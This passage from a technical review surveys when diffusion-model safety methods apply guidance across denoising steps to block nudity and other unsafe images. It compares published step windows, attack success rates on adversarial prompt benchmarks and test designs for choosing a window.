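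Methods that detect unsafe images during generation offer some indirect support for the idea that the earliest steps are decisive. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reads the network's internal state in the early steps, on the grounds that changing the prompt later leaves most of the image unchanged. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) uses the noise predictions and stops the run if they indicate an unsafe result. Guidance can act on a detectable sign of nudity, but the sign doesn't prove that the outcome is already fixed.

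Guidance limited to the early steps may also end too soon when the user supplies a picture to edit. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) traced how unsafe information reaches the new image and found that it begins to arrive in the early steps, whether it comes from a prompt or a picture. During editing, however, the supplied picture continues to add harmful detail through most of the run.

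All the window tests added repulsion to SAFREE, which had already altered the unsafe prompt, so closing the window at t = 0.8 removed only the added repulsion. The tests don't show that a system could safely switch off a negative prompt at step 10 with no other protection. The closest available figure for early guidance alone is Safe Denoiser's 63.3 percent on MMA-Diffusion, which is far too high for a system to rely on.

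Stopping early might also cause reverse activation, in which a negative prompt for glasses, used for only three steps, produced glasses. The repulsion tests showed no sign of this, since the shorter windows had the fewest unsafe images. But those tests used only prompts for nudity, and harmless prompts are most at risk. FID on harmless captions can't rule it out, because a few unexpected nudes among thousands of images would barely change the score.

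A direct test would repeat the moved-window experiment with an ordinary text negative prompt for nudity, without SAFREE, and split the first window at t = 0.9. If the delayed effect holds for unsafe content, guidance from t = 0.9 to 0.8 should prevent much more nudity than guidance from t = 1.0 to 0.9. If the earlier half works as well or better, the delay that Ban and colleagues measured for ordinary objects is a poor predictor of when negative prompts prevent unsafe content. The result would apply only to models with enough steps to separate the two halves, since early windows have failed in models that generate an image in four steps.

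## 2025 and 2026: how safety methods choose their steps, and where fixed windows fail

Few papers on safety methods test which steps their method needs. Most choose the steps for a practical reason, such as saving computing time or needing to measure something first, and then test how strong the guidance should be. The schedules from 2025 and 2026 therefore differ widely, and there is little evidence for the exact steps.

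### Skipping both ends to save time

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, leave the noisy image alone and change the prompt. At each guided step, a nudity detector scores the predicted clean image. If the score is too high, the method shifts the vectors that represent the prompt:

new prompt vectors = old prompt vectors + ρ × gradient of the safety score

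Here ρ sets the strength, and the gradient is the change to the vectors that would raise the safety score fastest. The changes accumulate in the published algorithm, so the sampler keeps using the altered prompt after the last update.

At a setting of 0.8, the updates run from step 5 to step 45 of 50. The algorithm printed in the same paper gives a narrower window, from 20 to 80 percent of the run, or about steps 10 to 40. The researchers choose the share of guided steps based mainly on running time, since every update needs a slow gradient calculation.

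Their mathematics suggests a better reason to skip the start. The method should use the average safety score of all the pictures that could still emerge, but it uses the score of their average picture. If half of those pictures show a clothed person and half a naked one, the average score is halfway between safe and unsafe, yet the average picture is a blur in which a detector may find nothing. Na and colleagues prove that the error is at most

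L × average distance between the possible pictures and their average

where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change from one picture to another. The distance shrinks as the noise falls, so the detector is least reliable in the first steps.

They didn't test this by moving the window. Their sensitivity test varied the share of guided steps around the middle of the run, which changes the start and the end at the same time. Guiding more steps made the images safer and changed them more.

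A table of running times seems to give figures for this. It labels three settings, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80, as detector thresholds, but they are probably shares of steps, because a higher threshold should mean fewer updates and a shorter run, and the time for four images instead rises from 23.9 to 50.8 seconds. If so, guiding 15, 40 and 80 percent of the steps kept 79, 88 and 92 percent of images free of nudity, compared with 8 percent for the unprotected model. The longest setting also used only a quarter of the strength. With Safety-Guided Flow, by contrast, longer windows let more nudity through.

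### Measuring first, then guiding

*SP-Guard* spends the first 10 of 50 steps measuring how risky the prompt is. At each of these steps it compares two directions, the one in which the prompt pushes the image and the one in which an unsafe concept would push it:

risk = average cosine similarity of (prompt − empty) and (unsafe − empty)

When there are several unsafe concepts, the sampler uses the highest average. From step 11, it multiplies its guidance by the risk and by a factor of 4.0, which drops to 1.0 at a later step that the paper doesn't specify. A prompt with a risk of 0.5 therefore gets a multiplier of 2.0 and then 0.5. A mask limits the guidance to the 10% of the latent's values where the unsafe direction is strongest.

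*SP-Guard* leaves its ten measuring steps unguided. Repulsion from stored images prevented the most nudity in those same steps, but *SP-Guard* still reduced unsafe images. On average, four automatic classifiers judged 78.5 percent of images from the Ring-A-Bell prompts unsafe without protection, 25.5 percent with *SP-Guard*, and 33.8 percent with Safe Latent Diffusion's Max preset, which has no warm-up.

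Max did better on the other three prompt sets, such as MMA-Diffusion (41.9 against 48.6 percent). But it damaged harmless images far more, with an FID of 33.85 against 20.78 (the unprotected model scored 19.36). Unsafe content can evidently still be removed after step 10, though perhaps less often than with an earlier start.

The designers justify the strong early phase with research showing that prompts mainly influence the early steps. The same research also supports guiding during the first ten steps, which they use for measurement. The trade-off between safety and preservation stayed about as good when they varied the maximum factor from 2.0 to 6.0 and when they replaced the sudden drop with a smooth fade, but they started guidance at step 11 in every test.

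### Full strength until late, then a fade

*Decoupled Safety Control* adds its corrections to an existing safety method from the first step. Once 72 percent of the steps are complete, it begins to reduce them:

remaining strength = 1 − (share completed − 0.72) / 0.28, but at least 0.15

In a 50-step run, the correction stays at full strength until step 36, falls to half strength by step 43, and remains at 15 percent from about step 48. The underlying method runs throughout.

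This schedule is much longer than the first 40 percent used in Safety-Guided Flow's main test, and it let fewer unsafe images through. With both methods running on top of SAFREE, five annotators who didn't know which method made each image found 13.1 percent unsafe on MMA-Diffusion, compared with 47.9 percent for Safety-Guided Flow. A correction that adapts to the current image can apparently run late without the harm that a constant push caused.

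An ablation partly tests the timing, but it changes strength as well. When the researchers replaced the stage that sets strength and fading with SAFREE's default behaviour, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 16.7 to 49.2 percent, the largest rise among the controller's five stages. Replacing any one of the other four raised the rate to between 39.4 and 46.2 percent, so the stages depend on one another. The researchers set the 72 percent figure using separate calibration prompts and report no results for other values.

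### A classifier that chooses the steps

*ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier instead of a schedule to choose when to intervene. The classifier is trained to recognise nudity directly in noisy latents, at every noise level. At each step it produces a heat map of the areas that look like nudity. If the map's average is high enough, the sampler pushes the image towards the class "clothed person" and away from "nude", with more force in the marked areas.

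Their ablation tests the choice of steps separately from the choice of places. The table gives the share of images that a vision-language model classified as safe or only partly exposed.

| Guidance | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, whole image | 86.6% | 64.6% | 53.1% |
| Chosen steps, whole image | 84.5% | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Every step, marked places | 85.2% | 74.7% | 55.5% |
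| Chosen steps, marked places | 88.7% | 83.5% | 59.0% |

Choosing which steps to guide made little difference when the guidance covered the whole image evenly, but it added 3.5 to 8.8 percentage points when combined with the marked places. So guiding fewer steps can be safer, as in the Safety-Guided Flow experiments, but the largest gain is about 7 images if the Ring-A-Bell set has its usual 79 prompts.

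The classifier probably skips few steps. With a threshold of 0.1, guidance is off only when the score is at least 1.28 standard deviations below the average of the training images. That would be about one step in ten if generated images resembled the training images. Kil and colleagues don't report which steps it skipped, so others can't use their results to decide where to put a window.

The results also depend on which detector judges the images. NudeNet, which is used to measure many of the attack success rates in this field, flagged 69.6 percent of the Ring-A-Bell images with protection and 68.4 percent without it. Kil and colleagues argue that NudeNet mistakes swimwear for nudity and fails to flag images that have collapsed into noise. However, their own measure counts partial exposure as a success.

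### Different negative prompts at different stages

A negative prompt can also change during the run, so that each part names whatever could go wrong at that stage. Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, trained a language model to write such schedules. Its instructions divide a 50-step run into four stages:

| Steps | What forms | Example of a negative prompt |
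|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Layout and number of subjects | "extra subjects" |
| 4–7 | Shape and pose | "extra limbs" |
| 8–11 | Identity and material | "plastic skin" |
| 12–50 | Fine detail | "blurry" |

The researchers wrote these stages into the instructions, so the experiment doesn't provide evidence that images form at these steps. It measured only preference for the results. A vision-language model chose the images with scheduled negative prompts over the default ones 56.5 percent of the time for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 62.3 percent for FLUX.1-dev. A separate model trained on human preferences chose them 58.8 percent of the time for Stable Diffusion 3.5 but only 35.0 percent for FLUX.1-dev.

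The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of changing negative prompts between stages, because the default settings don't include these negative prompts. Lim and Gandelsman did test the effect of such changes for positive prompts. A rewritten prompt that stayed the same throughout won 55.6 percent of the time against the default, and one that changed during the run won 60.1 percent. No equivalent test exists for negative prompts. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the trained model mostly settled on one general schedule of quality terms such as "blurry" and "low resolution", whatever the user asked for.

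The first stage may backfire if this method is adapted for safety. One example in the instructions applies "extra people, cluttered" for three steps and then replaces it. Ban and colleagues saw glasses appear under similar conditions, after three steps of a negative prompt against glasses. Lim and Gandelsman don't report whether extra people appeared.

### All the windows on one scale

The table shows the windows in this reference as shares of the steps completed. A window from step k to step m of N runs from (k − 1)/N to m/N. Where a paper gives noise times, the conversion assumes evenly spaced steps.

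| Method and use | Share of the run | How it acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Skip option in AUTOMATIC1111's interface, original maximum | 25–100% | Drops the negative prompt at every other step |
| Stable Diffusion Art, "ear" | 50–100% | Negative prompt |
| Stable Diffusion Art, "painting cartoon" | 30–100% | Negative prompt |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Weak | 30–100% | Text-based safety guidance |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 20–100% | Text-based safety guidance |
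| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | 14–100% | Text-based safety guidance |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 0–100% | Text-based safety guidance |
| Ban and colleagues, object removal | 13–50% | Negative prompt |
| Ban and colleagues, glasses induced | 0–10% | Negative prompt |
| Interval for Stable Diffusion XL | 30–80% | Positive guidance |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, short version | 0–25% | Negative prompt inside attention |
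| ANT, artists' styles | 6–100% | Reversal trained into the weights |
| ANT, nudity | 14–100% | Reversal trained into the weights |
| ANT, celebrities | 20–100% | Reversal trained into the weights |
| Hao and colleagues, physics in video | 0–100% | Push of constant length |
| Golan and colleagues, unusual designs | 0–36% or 0–54% | Growing list of negative words |
| Safe Denoiser, nudity | 0–22% | Repulsion from stored images |
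| Safe Denoiser, Chihuahuas | 20–80% | Repulsion from stored images |
| Safe Denoiser for text, toxicity | 0–25% | Repulsion from stored texts |
| Safety-Guided Flow, main test | 0–40% | Repulsion from stored images |
| Na and colleagues | About 10–90%, or 20–80% as printed | Changes to the prompt vectors |
| *SP-Guard* | 20–100% | Strong, then weaker |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 0–100% | Fades after 72% |
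| Lim and Gandelsman | 0–6%, 6–14%, 14–22%, 22–100% | A different negative prompt in each part |

The table excludes Dynamic Negative Guidance, Concept Removal Guidance, Shielded Diffusion and Kil and colleagues' classifier because they choose their steps during the run.

Ban and colleagues recommend steps 5 to 15 of a 30-step run, which cover 13 to 50 percent of it, or 17 to 50 percent if step 5 counts as already completed. Safety-Guided Flow's main window covers the first 40 percent, which would be steps 1 to 12 of the same run. The two windows share steps 5 to 12, or 8 of the 11 steps that Ban and colleagues recommend.

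Nearly all the windows designed to prevent nudity include the steps just after the first fifth of the run. The exception is Safe Latent Diffusion's Weak preset, which was the least effective of the four presets. A developer should therefore be most reluctant to switch guidance off in that part of the run without testing. The pattern doesn't prove that those steps matter most, since most of the windows are wide and designers borrow from each other.

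The methods differ more in how they treat the first tenth of the denoising steps. Text-based guidance often starts later, while repulsion from stored images usually starts at the first step, though there are exceptions to both. The same fraction of steps can also correspond to different noise levels in different methods.

### When the whole run has four steps

A window defined as a share of the run needs enough steps to divide. In a four-step model, each step is a quarter of the run, so the first 20 percent is 0.8 of a step. A program that rounds down will apply no guidance, while one that rounds up, or that guides every step starting inside the window, will guide step 1 and cover 25 percent of the run. Ban and colleagues' window contains only one complete step, the second.

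Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, tested methods designed for long runs on an eight-step version of FLUX and a four-step MeanFlow model, which predicts the average velocity over each long step. To be fair to the older methods, they tried both the original windows and guidance over the full run, and adjusted the strength for each.

| Model and method | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | MMA-Diffusion, nudity | Ring-A-Bell, violence | FID, harmless prompts |
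|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, 8 steps, no protection | 64.6% | 66.5% | 82.4% | 62.31 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2% | 63.2% | 88.4% | 62.22 |
| Na and colleagues | 65.8% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 62.29 |
| Choi and Yoon | 26.6% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 62.07 |
| MeanFlow, 4 steps, no protection | 70.9% | 41.7% | 80.8% | 59.95 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 65.8% | 33.0% | 76.0% | 60.50 |
| Na and colleagues | 67.1% | 40.3% | 76.0% | 60.08 |
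| Choi and Yoon | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49.6% | 59.98 |

Safety-Guided Flow did little to stop attacks, and on some sets the attack success rate was higher than without protection. Choi and Yoon had also tried it over the full run, so the window alone can't explain the failure. Their explanation is that such methods add up many small corrections, and that with only a few steps, each correction has to be so large that it pushes the image away from anything the model would naturally generate.

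Some older methods can still work with few steps. On a different four-step model, Na and colleagues raised the share of images that a judge found free of violence from 2 to 80 percent, although the pictures changed a great deal. That model encodes prompts with CLIP. FLUX also uses a language-model encoder, which spreads a word's meaning over the whole prompt, and Choi and Yoon argue that this makes unsafe content harder to remove by changing prompt vectors. A simpler problem in the nudity tests was that the method made no change when the detector found nothing in the preview, so the finished image was the same as without protection.

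### Changing the velocity itself

Choi and Yoon's own method applies the idea behind Safe Denoiser to the velocity, replacing the average over all the possible pictures with the average over the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two depends on how the probability of a safe result changes with the noisy image. A classifier supplies an estimate of that probability from the predicted clean image, which gives

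change in velocity = λ × t/(1 − t) × gradient of g / (1 − g)

where g is the estimated probability that the image is unsafe and λ is the strength. The last part has the same form as Dynamic Negative Guidance, with a classifier in place of the probability tracked from step to step. It also grows very quickly as g approaches 1, which was one of the objections to that method.

The factor t/(1 − t) acts as a schedule. It is infinite at t = 1, where the run begins, so Choi and Yoon cap it with a setting called t_max. The cap determines how much of the guidance falls on step 1. If the four steps are evenly spaced, the factor at step 1 is 17 with t_max at 0.95 and 50 with t_max at 0.99. It then falls to about 2.9 at step 2, 1.0 at step 3 and 0.3 at step 4.

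| Setting | Step 1's share of the total factor, 4 steps | Attack success, 4-step model | Attack success, 8-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance at step 1 | 0% | 26.6% | 58.2% |
| t_max = 0.95 | 80% | 15.2% | 36.7% |
| t_max = 0.99 | 92% | 6.3% | 26.6% |

Choi and Yoon take this as evidence that early steps are critical, but leaving out step 1 also removes most of the guidance. With the same λ, skipping step 1 lowers the total factor over the four steps from about 21 to 4, and raising t_max to 0.99 increases it to 54. The table therefore doesn't show whether early guidance matters because of its timing or its strength. A fair comparison would increase λ at the other steps to make up for the lost guidance.

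Even so, the result is a problem for any rule that delays the start of a safety method. In the eight-step model, skipping step 1 left the attack success rate only about six points below the unprotected 64.6 percent. One step is 2 percent of a 50-step run but 12.5 percent of an eight-step run.

The strong first step can worsen images from harmless prompts. In a test on such prompts at the highest λ, the eight-step model had an FID of 67.47 with t_max at 0.99 and 61.47 when the sampler skipped step 1 (lower is better). Choi and Yoon mostly avoid this by first comparing each prompt with a list of unsafe words and guiding only the risky prompts. The filter also keeps harmless requests fast, at 0.96 seconds per image instead of 2.16. However, it could miss a harmless-looking prompt that leads to an unsafe image.

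### Changing the weights instead

In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) found that fast models are often less safe than the slower models they were distilled from, and that reducing the number of steps consistently raises the share of unsafe images. Standard erasure training was also less effective on the fast models.

They give two reasons. First, a slight change to the noisy image or to a fast model's weights can greatly alter the next step. Second, many fast models learn to imitate a teacher that uses guidance, so the guidance becomes part of their weights. This distorts the direction that erasure methods use to represent a concept. These models also usually run without a separate empty-prompt prediction, so an ordinary negative prompt has nothing to replace.

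The proposed remedy, DICE, is a further round of training. It takes a clean picture of the unwanted concept made by the fast model, mixes it with noise, and trains the model to move away from the concept at that noise level. The noise levels come from anywhere on the line between noise and picture, not just the few levels the finished model uses. A second part of the training keeps other outputs close to those of the original fast model.

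On FLUX Schnell, a fast version of FLUX, DICE reduced the share of unsafe images to 4.6 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for the best earlier erasure method that Ziv and Sharif tested. DICE's protection applies at every step, so there is no window to choose when running the model.

A developer who can't retrain the model can also apply the negative prompt inside the attention layers. Value Sign Flip does this for fast models by reversing the sign of the negative prompt's values. Wherever the image matches an unwanted word, the layer then subtracts that word's features.

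### When a picture supplies the unsafe content

A window can also fail because unsafe content keeps entering after the window closes. This happens when a transformer model edits a harmful picture that the user supplied.

For such a system, closing the window after 20 or 40 percent of the steps would leave more than half of the run unprotected. A developer who offers both functions probably needs two schedules, or one that adapts to the image's content. The experiments that supported early windows used only text prompts.

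### How to test a window on one's own model

The best window depends on the model, the sampler and the kind of guidance, so a developer has to measure it by changing which steps the window covers while keeping the prompts, the starting noise and everything else the same.

The first sweep finds where guidance matters. For a 50-step model, one could guide only steps 1 to 5, then only steps 6 to 10, and so on, always at the same strength. Short blocks are especially useful at the start, since the published tests of repulsion never split the first ten steps. It also helps to guide every step except one block. If leaving out a block makes no difference, guidance at the other steps can make up for it.

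The second sweep varies the length from the best starting point, once with equal strength and once with an equal total:

| Number of guided steps | Strength, equal-strength test | Strength, equal-total test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.125 |

If longer windows do worse only at the same strength per step, the problem is probably too much guidance overall, and a weaker push might be safe at every step. If they do worse only with the same total guidance, the early steps probably need the full strength. The total should add up the pushes the sampler applies, not the strength settings, because the same setting can have very different effects at different steps, as it does in velocity editing.

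With four steps, there are only 15 possible combinations of guided steps, so a developer can test them all.

Each setting needs three measurements. The first is the attack success rate on prompts written to elicit unsafe images. At a rate of 20 percent, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points with 79 prompts, which is too large to distinguish similar windows, and 1.3 points with 1,000 prompts. Using the same starting noise for every setting makes the comparison more precise, because one can count how many images change from unsafe to safe between settings and how many change from safe to unsafe.

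Users can also retry a prompt, so Ziv and Sharif generate five images per prompt and count the prompt as unsafe if any image is unsafe. A 4.6 percent chance of an unsafe image on each attempt would become a 21 percent chance of at least one over five independent attempts.

The second measurement is the effect on harmless prompts. FID and the CLIP score show whether general quality falls, and comparing each image with the version generated without protection shows how much the guidance changes the image. The prompts should include beaches, classical statues and medical drawings, where a nudity filter is most likely to interfere.

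The third is induced content, meaning unsafe images from harmless prompts that produced safe images without guidance. Measuring it takes many more images because the rate should be very low. If 3,000 images from harmless prompts include no unsafe ones, the true rate is probably below 0.1 percent. Because of the risk of reverse activation, some runs should stop guidance after three to five steps, with an unrelated negative prompt as a control.

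Automatic detectors can give very different results, as they did on the images from Kil and colleagues, so it helps to use at least two and have people check a sample. Developers shouldn't evaluate the guidance with the same detector that steers it. They should choose the window on one set of prompts and confirm it on another, then repeat the test after changing the model, the sampler or the number of steps.
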